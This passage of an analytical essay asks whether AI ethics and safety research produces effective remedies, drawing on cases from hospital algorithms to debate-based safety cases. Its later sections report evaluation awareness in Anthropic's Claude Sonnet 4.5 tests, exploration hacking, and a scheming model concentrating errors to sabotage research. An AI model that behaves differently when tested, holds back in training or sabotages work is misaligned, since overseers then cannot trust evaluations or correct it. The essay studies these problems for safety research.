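| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair, such as the people who act on a score |
| Portability | Assuming that a tool built for one setting will suit another |
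| Formalism | Treating a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of a contested idea such as fairness |
| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people around it |
| Solutionism | Overlooking the possibility that the best solution does not involve technology |

An invented example shows how the framing trap works. Suppose software recommends releasing 60 out of 100 white defendants and 60 out of 100 Black defendants before trial. The software's impact ratio, the measure New York uses for hiring tools, is 1. But judges make the final decision. If they follow 90% of the recommendations to release white defendants and 70% of those to release Black defendants, and detain everyone else, 54 white defendants and 42 Black defendants go free. The ratio for the whole court is 42/54, or 0.78. An engineer who tested only the software would report that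 it was fair.

Selbst and colleagues advised designers to include the people around the software when they define the problem. They did not conclude that researchers should stop proposing remedies. In the court example, their advice would mean a specific change, which is to measure judges' decisions as well as the software's recommendations.

Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, warn that "debiasing" a dataset can make a problem seem solved and discourage work on its causes. They cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words in language software) mostly hid the bias. Words stereotypically associated with women still clustered together afterwards. This is good evidence that a fix can look better than it is, but it does not show that anyone stopped working on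 the causes as a result.

Money may also steer researchers towards problems with technical answers. Technology companies sponsor major AI conferences and hold much of the data and expertise that fairness research needs. They can influence the field without suppressing anything, because researchers may come to prefer questions that suit their sponsors. Some AI ethicists therefore want an independent research agenda that concentrates on who holds power over a system and which groups it harms most. The worry is reasonable, but complete independence would make some fixes harder to test. Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, needed the manufacturer's help to test theirs on a national dataset.

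Wang and Blok, in *Why putting artificial intelligence ethics into practice is not enough*, object to working on one product at a time. They borrow the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage. Someone who inspects the wires individually will not understand why the bird cannot fly away, because the obstacle is the way the wires fit together. They call a problem structural when it results from large-scale patterns that no single person or organisation directs or intends. One of their examples, from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, is sweatshop labour. A factory owner who breaks labour law is liable, but the owner depends on contracts from clothing brands, which compete fiercely to sell new fashions, and a shopper who switches to second-hand clothes will not change that.

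Structural problems are difficult for anyone who demands workable interventions, because nobody controls them. Young argued that everyone involved shares a responsibility to work together for change. Wang and Blok offer twelve questions for developers, policymakers and affected people to discuss in workshops. A company can answer the question of who will be accountable if the system causes harm, but the question of how the system can contribute to a fairer society is so broad that almost any answer would fit. Wang and Blok present their approach as a first attempt and have not tested whether such workshops change what developers build.

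Some structural problems can be partly addressed. Obermeyer proposes that Medicare set criteria for the algorithms it pays for. This proposal specifies who would act, and it would change the incentives of a whole industry.

Looking for a fix can also improve a diagnosis. Obermeyer and colleagues retrained the hospital algorithm with a new label, which provided strong evidence that the old label had caused much of the bias. But changing the label did not address the reasons Black patients received less care for the same illnesses, the kind of problem Wang and Blok fear ethicists will neglect.

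### Criticism that guides no action

Many critics say they want to reduce harm, so it is fair to ask whether their work helps anyone do it. In *The uselessness of AI ethics*, Munn (2022) asks this about the more than 80 sets of ethical principles that governments, companies and professional bodies had published by then. Munn calls the principles meaningless because a company can define words such as "fairness" and "sustainability" to suit its plans, isolated because engineers train and work in places that largely ignore ethics, and toothless because companies face no penalty for breaking them. In 2019, for example, Google announced a council to review its AI projects but gave it no power to stop any of them.

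The best evidence Munn cites is an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, who told software engineering students and professional developers to consider their profession's code of ethics. This made no discernible difference compared with a control group. Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed people at five companies developing AI, who all said that ethics was important but that their development practices did not take it into account. Munn also calls the principles dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work, but gives no estimate of how much.

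Ratti replies that Munn faults principles for not being rules, when they are more like provisions in a constitution, which give general guidance and leave communities to write specific standards. The dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, shows why a universal rule may be impossible. Its maker considered it fair because a given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants. The news organisation ProPublica considered it unfair because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have received a high-risk score than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending, an imperfect predictor generally cannot pass both tests. A guideline can still require developers to choose a measure of fairness and explain their choice. This is a good defence of general principles, but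 someone has to write the specific standards, and Munn's complaint is that companies carry on as before.

*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* concedes that principles are a poor starting point for explicit design rules, but suggests that they can influence the culture in which people develop AI. The experiment by McNamara and colleagues cannot rule this out, because it tested a single reminder rather than years of exposure.

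Others reply that many guidelines already include what Munn wants. Jobin and colleagues surveyed 84 of them in 2019 and found that 73 mentioned transparency and 60 mentioned responsibility. Munn's narrower recommendations, including audits, datasheets and model cards, are more specific than these principles. But specific proposals can fail too. Many model cards omit limitations, though researchers could at least measure that failure by counting the missing sections.

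Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, made a different complaint in a 2021 essay, which used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts companies' inflated claims about their technology and turns the promises into warnings. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, suggests that people who predict ruin are often selling something. Exaggeration can also lead to the wrong remedy. A critic who believed that feeds controlled people's political opinions would expect a new ranking to change those opinions dramatically, but most of the feed experiments found small effects or none.

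Vinsel also faults researchers who publicly denounce technology's harms and then study fashionable products that few people use yet, according to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Heeding this criticism would direct more effort to harms that people already suffer, but critics who wait until a product is widely used miss the period before release, when developers can change its design more easily. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. In 2026, for example, AI models did break into real computer systems. Critics can avoid criti-hype by testing what a system does instead of relying on its maker's description.

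### Refusal as an intervention

Sara Watson writes in the Tow Center's *Strategies for Constructive Technology Criticism* that criticism that only rejects technology does little good, because society has accepted many technologies as inevitable. Watson wants critics to propose concrete ways to address problems. Supporters of refusal reply that declining to build or use a system can be one such way. Birhane and colleagues point out that some systems may be oppressive simply because of where and how people apply them, so making them more accurate would not help.

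Wang and Blok ask whether Amazon should ever have developed its automated recruiting tool, which discriminated against women. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had stopped the program from penalising CVs that contained the word "women's" but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways, and that the company had abandoned it.

A refusal is specific enough to act on if it states who will stop, which system or use they will stop, and what would count as a breach. The EU's AI Act, for example, forbids companies to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. City bans on police face recognition also identify a user and a technology, while "Stop harmful AI" identifies neither. Whoever refuses must also have the authority to do so. A hospital can decline to buy a product and an engineer can decline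 to work on it, but neither can stop a rival from selling or building it.

Refusing to use a system is easier to verify than most fixes, but it is harder to show that refusal leaves people better off. Someone still has to allocate home care, choose patients or read job applications, and may do it just as unfairly. A hospital that dropped its risk score would achieve little if its staff then chose patients by past spending. A complete proposal would therefore include a replacement for the system and a comparison of their results. The Arkansas patient who asked the state to return to human assessments at least proposed a replacement.

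Supporters of refusal may object that this still makes critics responsible for designing a replacement. They have a strong case when a system does serious harm and people managed tolerably without it, since there is no reason to keep it running while someone looks for a perfect alternative. Their case is weaker when people depend on the service the system provides.

### Agre's attempt to join criticism and building

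Philip Agre, who received his doctorate in 1988 for AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later became a social scientist, tried to be both a critic and a builder, an approach he called "critical technical practice". Agre (1997) recalls that AI researchers answered critics by asking for their alternative, by which they meant programs that solved problems better than anyone else's. Agre thought this was the wrong test, because a field needs to be able to examine its concepts even when no new program results. Researchers also used words such as "planning" so loosely that they could describe almost any program as another planner, which made a real alternative hard to recognise.

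Agre believed that people mostly improvise in familiar surroundings instead of following plans worked out in their heads. He spent a couple of years recording everyday episodes, such as washing the dishes, in great detail. His fellow student David Chapman then wrote, with some help from Agre, a program called Pengi that played a video game by improvising instead of carrying out a full plan.

Pengi introduced useful methods but was not the clear alternative its builders had hoped for. It viewed the game from above and had no body, so it had no real location in the game. Anything on the screen might matter at any moment, and Pengi could keep track of an object only by following it across the screen. Agre concluded that the design had repeated some of the confusions of the older methods.

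Agre describes four obstacles. Critics have to notice the assumptions behind existing methods, turn a new intuition into a working technique, and stop colleagues from dismissing the technique as nothing new. They then have to apply it to real problems, which usually means combining it with older methods that pull it back towards the old approach. Success can also cause problems. Other researchers cited the Pengi paper widely, but Agre thought this was partly because the American military was increasingly interested in autonomous battlefield robots.

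Agre gave up the idea of a clean break and came to value technical failures as clues to deeper mistakes in the field. The passage quoted in Northeastern University Library's *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* describes the "split identity" this requires, with one foot in design and the other in critique. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, sees Agre's lasting contribution less as a viable alternative form of AI than as a way to make technical researchers examine their own practice. Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, discuss other computer scientists who describe "waking up" from a narrow technical approach. These accounts show that people can learn to do both design and critique, but they don't show that such people propose better remedies than others do.

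### The burden of proof and the cost of partial fixes

Part of the dispute is about what the terms mean. People who reject "solutions" often mean technical fixes, while people who demand "interventions" may mean any change that reduces harm, including a law or a decision not to build something. By the second definition, a supporter of refusal is already proposing an intervention. Munn and Ratti also disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that principles alone do not change a product.

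It is unreasonable to expect people harmed by an AI system to find the remedy. The company that sells the system usually has the data, staff and authority to change it, so it should bear most of that burden. Researchers can reasonably stop at a diagnosis. But if they say their work will reduce harm, they should at least identify who could act on it and what measurement would show an improvement, which is much less work than designing a fix.

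There is little evidence on whether partial fixes delay larger ones. Improvements to facial analysis software in 2018 did not prevent San Francisco from banning police use of face recognition in 2019, or IBM from leaving the market in 2020. New York City is a more worrying case, because it has had a law against biased hiring software since 2021 and still does not require employers to correct the bias. But without that law, the council might have passed nothing. Researchers could compare cities that adopted a modest rule with similar cities that did not, and see which were more likely to pass a stronger rule within five years.

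## What the cases with effective interventions have in common

No case produced more than a partial fix. Nobody has shown that an intervention reduced harm to people outside an experiment, so "effective" here means only that a measured stand-in for the harm, such as an error rate, improved. The table compares the hospital algorithm and the seven later cases on the four questions and on four features that might explain the results.

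| Case | Specific proposal | Tested | Adopted | Harm fell | Measurable target | Actor able to act | Cost to that actor | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm | Yes | Yes, on stored records | Unclear | Bias in the records fell, effect on patients unknown | Excess illness at equal scores | Manufacturer | Low | Press, state regulators |
| Facial analysis | Yes | Yes, by repeat audits | Yes, by the audited companies | Errors fell, effect on arrests unknown | Error rate by group | Software companies | Moderate | Audits that named companies |
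| Documentation | Yes | Barely | Widely, but with gaps | Unknown | Completeness only | Developers | Low, with some legal risk | Weak, except for EU law |
| New York hiring law | Yes | No | In law, but few audits found | Unknown | Impact ratio, with no limit | Employers, who rarely control the software | Audit fees, risk of lawsuits | Weak enforcement |
| Alignment research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Better on tests, effect in public use unknown | Human preferences, misalignment tests | AI developers | Low, and products improved | Little needed |
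| Safety frameworks | Yes | Partly, in real releases | Yes, then partly made law | Unknown | Thresholds, some of them vague | Frontier developers | High | Laws, incidents, staff |
| Social media feeds | Yes | Yes, in field experiments | Mostly as an option for users | Slightly, for some participants | Survey scores | Platforms | Varies with the change | Laws and lawsuits, mainly over children |
| Calls for a pause | In part | No | No, apart from brief company pauses | No evidence | None agreed | Nobody with worldwide authority | Very high | Campaigns |

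The clearest improvements came in the cases of the hospital algorithm, facial analysis and alignment research. In all three, researchers could state the target as a number, and the organisation that controlled the system could improve that number without giving up much. Employers in New York also had to publish a number, but they could seldom change the software. The feed researchers had a number too, but they could only test new rankings, not make a platform adopt them.

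Outside pressure mattered less consistently. It prompted facial analysis companies to act, but human feedback spread with almost no outside pressure because it made products more attractive.

Low cost helps an intervention spread but doesn't make it work. Ruster cites a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of corporate ethics in America's thousand largest companies in the 1990s. Most of the companies had adopted cheap measures such as ethics codes, but they varied widely in whether they put those measures into practice. Model cards have similarly spread widely but been put into practice unevenly.

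### Immature science

One explanation for the shortage of working interventions is that nobody yet knows how to build them. This fits alignment research best, since developers have no general solution to reward hacking and no proven way to supervise work that people cannot judge. It fits documentation worst, since developers can test a model on different groups and record where it fails without any new science.

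Researchers themselves are fairly optimistic. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate technical research areas from a list of 105, on a scale from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, which meant more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two averages:

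promise = importance × tractability.

Monitoring of AI agents scored 19.7 out of a possible 25 when its ratings for importance and tractability were multiplied (4.67 × 4.22). Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. Eight areas, all concerning either computer security or a deep understanding of how models work, scored high on importance but not on tractability. These probably need larger and longer programmes.

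This is some evidence, though not strong, against a general claim that the science is too immature. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, they mostly rated their own specialities, and the top-ranked area owes its place to three or four people. The definition of importance also assumed that somebody would apply the solutions, so the survey cannot show whether anyone would, and many of the cases stalled at that step.

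### Structural causes and technical tools

Another explanation is that harms arise from laws, business models and workplace habits, while researchers mostly offer changes to software. Ruster examines this with the framework in Nabavi and Browne's *Five Ps* (2022), which divides the places where someone can intervene into four "leverage zones".

| Zone | What an intervention changes | Example from the cases |
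|---|---|---|
| Parameter | Algorithms and their settings | A new label for the hospital algorithm |
| Process | Technical and social procedures, and feedback | Repeat audits of facial analysis software |
| Pathway | Rules, incentives and flows of information | New York's hiring law |
| Purpose | Aims and basic assumptions | A decision that a feed should no longer maximise engagement |

Changing a system's purpose could transform it most but is also the hardest change to make. Ruster's review found four common barriers to responsible practice: developers see their tools as neutral, staff lack the power to act, work is split among so many people that nobody feels responsible for the whole, and the organisation's culture discourages concern. These barriers occur in all four zones, whereas toolkits, checklists and similar technical approaches change only parameters and processes.

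Face recognition fits this explanation best, because British police gave up a less biased setting to get more leads. The obstacle was their priorities, which a better setting would not have changed.

The New York law fits the explanation worst, because it was a legal intervention in the pathway zone and still achieved little. The hospital algorithm also fits poorly, since changing one parameter removed most of the measured bias. A defender of the structural view could reply that the underlying gap in care remained.

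Ruster recommends six broader approaches, such as independent ethics boards and contracts that require suppliers to provide model cards. The review matches these approaches to barriers but does not compare their results with those of technical fixes. Nobody in the eight cases changed an organisation's purpose and then measured the outcome, so the claim that such changes achieve the most remains untested.

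### Incentives of those able to act

Perhaps the people who could reduce a harm have little reason to. The New York law is the best example, since employers risked more by publishing a bad audit than by publishing nothing.

Incentives also affect individuals. Ruster cites interviews by Widder and colleagues with software engineers, who could identify ethical problems without a checklist. Many did nothing about them because they feared losing their income, job prospects or right to stay in the country. Training such engineers to recognise more problems would not help much.

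Safety frameworks are the worst fit for the explanation that organisations act when they have an incentive. Developers adopted them before any law required it, and OpenAI later delayed a model and restricted features it could have sold. The companies may have wanted to reassure staff, customers and legislators. But if incentives are inferred from whether an organisation acted, the explanation becomes circular and no case could count against it. A fair test would first estimate what an organisation stood to gain or lose by acting, then predict whether it would act.

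### Rewards for researchers

Researchers may also gain more from discovering a new problem than from testing a fix for an old one. Research on documentation fits this explanation best, since several teams have counted the gaps in model cards but only one experiment appears to have tested whether better cards change which models people choose. The explanation is weakest for alignment research, where three other groups examined a fix called inoculation prompting within about a year of Anthropic's study.

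There is little direct evidence for this explanation. Arb Research, a research consultancy, publishes an annual survey of technical AI safety. The 2025 edition lists 17 publications on emergent misalignment, a newly discovered problem, and four on inoculation prompting, a remedy for it. The explanation predicts this imbalance, but the remedy was newer, and some of the 17 publications may also have tested fixes.

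Interviews with practitioners come closer to measuring rewards. Rakova and colleagues, whose study Ruster summarises, found that work on responsible AI in companies often went unrecognised or depended on volunteers. The finding concerns employees rather than academics and covers all responsible AI work, including the search for new problems.

No published study appears to have compared the career rewards for diagnosing AI harms with those for testing remedies. A conference could provide useful data by comparing reviewers' scores for the two kinds of paper. Even if the scores were equal, tests of remedies might still be rare because they usually require a company's cooperation, while researchers can diagnose harms from public datasets without it.

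### Harms without an agreed measure

Some harms are hard to reduce because nobody agrees how to measure them. Calls for a pause are the clearest case, because developers and governments have no shared test for when it would be safe to continue. This explanation fits the hospital algorithm least well, because that case had an agreed measure, yet there is still no public record that hospitals used the corrected version.

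The difficulty is greater in AI safety than in AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers had long studied injustice and other tangible harms, while safety researchers mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI's growing abilities. Researchers can count the people affected by an existing harm, but for a future harm they have to find a substitute, such as how often a model misbehaves in a simulation.

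### Kingdon's account of policy change

Weak incentives explain more of the cases in the table than any other single factor, but they cannot explain timing. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people involved in American health and transport policy.

Kingdon described three developments that proceed largely independently. The public and officials recognise a condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political conditions change, for instance after an election or a shift in public mood. Major change becomes likely when all three coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window. Windows soon close, so a proposal usually has to be ready beforehand. Advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep promoting it until they can attach it to a problem that politicians want to solve.

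Safety frameworks fit this account well, because when legislators decided to act, they could copy the companies' existing policies. The pause campaign, by contrast, had politicians' attention in 2023 but no method for verifying a pause. When MIRI's researchers published a method in 2025, there was no political will for a pause.

Kingdon's account adds two points to the five explanations. A single missing element can block change even when the others are in place, so searching for one main cause may be misguided. Researchers also have a reason to develop and test remedies that nobody currently wants. New York shows the problem with neglecting this work, since the city passed its law before anyone had tested whether its definition of a hiring tool would work.

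The account is better at explaining past changes than at predicting future ones, because observers usually recognise a policy window only after a law has passed. It also applies less to companies, since a company like Anthropic could add inoculation prompts to its training without waiting for an election.

### How research agendas explain their usefulness

A remedy will be ready in time only if researchers have thought about who might use it. The Arb Research survey gives a theory of change for most of the roughly 70 research agendas it covers. For monitoring a model's written reasoning, the theory is that supervisors can spot bad intentions before the model acts on them. According to the entry, this will work only if the written reasoning continues to reflect how the model reaches its decisions. Someone could test whether that condition holds, and abandon or revise the agenda if it doesn't.

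Other entries are much vaguer. One proposes using democratic and pluralist principles to "guide AI development, alignment, and deployment somehow". The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the areas, so they may have introduced some of the vagueness.

The safety agenda with the most workers is improving models by repeatedly adjusting their outputs. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff do this work, at most of the large developers. Its theory of change is one of the least reassuring, since it is largely a list of assumptions, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. Companies adopt the work anyway because it improves their products. An intervention can evidently be adopted without a good theory of change, but it is then hard to tell whether it will prevent the harm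 that safety researchers fear.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a public funder, argues that researchers drift towards problems that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable" because they cannot easily tell which ones matter most. To address this, the team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, before anyone can complete it. The gaps in the argument become research questions that the institute can pay specialists from other fields to work on.

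The institute's Alignment Project, launched in 2025 with governments, charities and AI companies, funds work of this kind. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, but a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. UK AISI said in its launch announcement that it had deliberately chosen areas the safety community underrates, which could correct the drift towards fashionable problems. Success would still depend on developers using the results, and neither of the project's two stated aims, preventing harmful actions and designing systems that do not attempt them, covers that step.

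*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, published in 2024 by Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, is aimed at different users. It collects technical questions whose answers would help governments and others oversee AI, such as how to verify what a developer's computers are doing. The resulting tools could reduce harm by making a rule enforceable, as chip monitoring would do for MIRI's proposed treaty. However, a verification method is of little use until a regulator has the authority and the will to apply it.

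### The turn to practical interpretability

In 2025, after disappointing results, a Google DeepMind team working on interpretability, the study of AI models' internal workings, gave up its aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the new procedure. Researchers choose a goal that matters for safety, find a "proxy task" that they can measure on current models, and try the simplest methods first.

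The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. It improved the tools' technical scores without learning whether they were useful. When it tried them on practical tasks, they mostly failed to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data, though they helped researchers discover unexpected things inside models. The team then cut back the work. Arb Research still counted 44 publications on such methods in the year to November 2025.

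Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show what the practical approach can achieve. The measured rate of misalignment had fallen to zero, but only because the model recognised the tests and behaved well in them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The result stopped Anthropic from relying on a misleading score, though it did not make the model safer.

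Nanda and colleagues admit that interpretability researchers, themselves included, prefer "fancy" techniques. Their admission is some of the most candid evidence about researchers' motives, but it concerns a preference for elaborate methods rather than for new problems.

A critic of the essay objected that demanding a theory of change steers people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that this might be true and wants some researchers to keep following their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. As a compromise, it suggests exploring freely for a couple of weeks, then looking for a practical task the findings help with. That seems reasonable for a company team with urgent problems, but a poor rule for the whole field, because some ideas take years to become useful.

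In a companion essay, Google DeepMind also considers whether developers would adopt interpretability methods. Some methods would require considerable changes to training systems, and collecting better training data might work just as well. To be adopted, a method therefore has to work better than easier alternatives.

### From a debate experiment to reduced harm

The UK AI Security Institute's work on debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge, gives the most complete chain. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that uses a model trained through debate for AI research, and ask what would have to be true for the model not to sabotage the work. Their argument has four steps, and reducing harm requires two more.

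| Step | What has to be true | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training | Both debaters have learned to argue nearly as well as they can | Weakest step: a model may hold back during training |
| 2. Honesty | At that point, the model is wrong in only a small share of cases | A false argument may be too complicated to refute, or the judge may be biased |
| 3. Use | Further training keeps the error rate low after release | The model may change as it learns |
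| 4. Damage | So few errors cannot add up to serious harm | The model may concentrate its errors or coordinate between tasks |
| 5. Adoption | Developers use the method and accept its restrictions | It may be slower or more expensive than rivals' methods |
| 6. Harm | Sabotage becomes rarer than it would have been | Nobody has a baseline for comparison |

Training is the weakest step because the others depend on it and nobody knows how to guarantee that it works. A model might avoid making good counterarguments so that training does not reinforce them, which is called exploration hacking. Its performance would then seem to level off when it could still improve. Buhl and colleagues call this a "major gap" and suggest several ways to detect it, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back.

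The evidence for step 2 is mixed. Debate has improved judges' accuracy when debaters had information the judges lacked, but not consistently when judges and debaters had the same information.

For step 4, suppose the model takes *n* actions in a task, a share *ε* of them are bad, and sabotage requires *Z* bad actions. The expected number of bad actions is *nε*. With invented figures of 1,000 actions and a 0.1% error rate, the model would take one bad action per task on average. If sabotage required ten and the errors were independent, it would happen by chance in about one in nine million tasks.

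A scheming model's errors would not be independent. It could behave perfectly in nine tasks and make ten bad moves in the tenth, which is the same average as one bad move per task. UK AISI recognises the general problem that a capable model might choose when to fail. Buhl and colleagues would therefore keep the model in an offline data centre, have another model check its papers, and reset the data centre after each task. They limit their argument to settings where a few mistakes cannot cause a disaster, and accept that current techniques cannot make the argument convincing.

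Adoption is more promising, because several AI companies have committed to producing safety cases or similar documents for their most capable models, though this does not commit them to using debate. Specialists may also not accept the arguments. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which compares alignment safety cases with established practice in safety engineering, finds "significant limitations" in the alignment community's approach.

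The chain is still useful because it shows where an experiment would matter most. A reliable test for exploration hacking would strengthen every later step, while another small improvement in judges' accuracy would not close the largest gap.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. The actors with a clear measure also tended to control the system and face low costs, so any of the three could explain their success. Some rows also combine different results. Face recognition would count as a success if the case ended with the companies' improved software, but as a failure if it covered only the British police.

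The cases were also chosen with their outcomes known, and well-documented cases are more likely to involve determined researchers and cooperative companies. Many diagnoses that nobody followed up would never have been included. Researchers could reduce this bias by drawing a random sample of harms reported in one year and recording who could act on each, how much money or effort it would take, and what pressure they were under, before finding out what happened.

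A more serious bias favours harms that people can measure. An error rate is easy to track, while a loss of trust or a small risk of catastrophe is not, so interventions that reduce errors will look more effective even if the other harms matter more. Arb Research admits a similar bias in its survey, which mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". Nanda and colleagues warn that even a well-chosen measure can mislead. A lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it ought to lie, could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss real deception.
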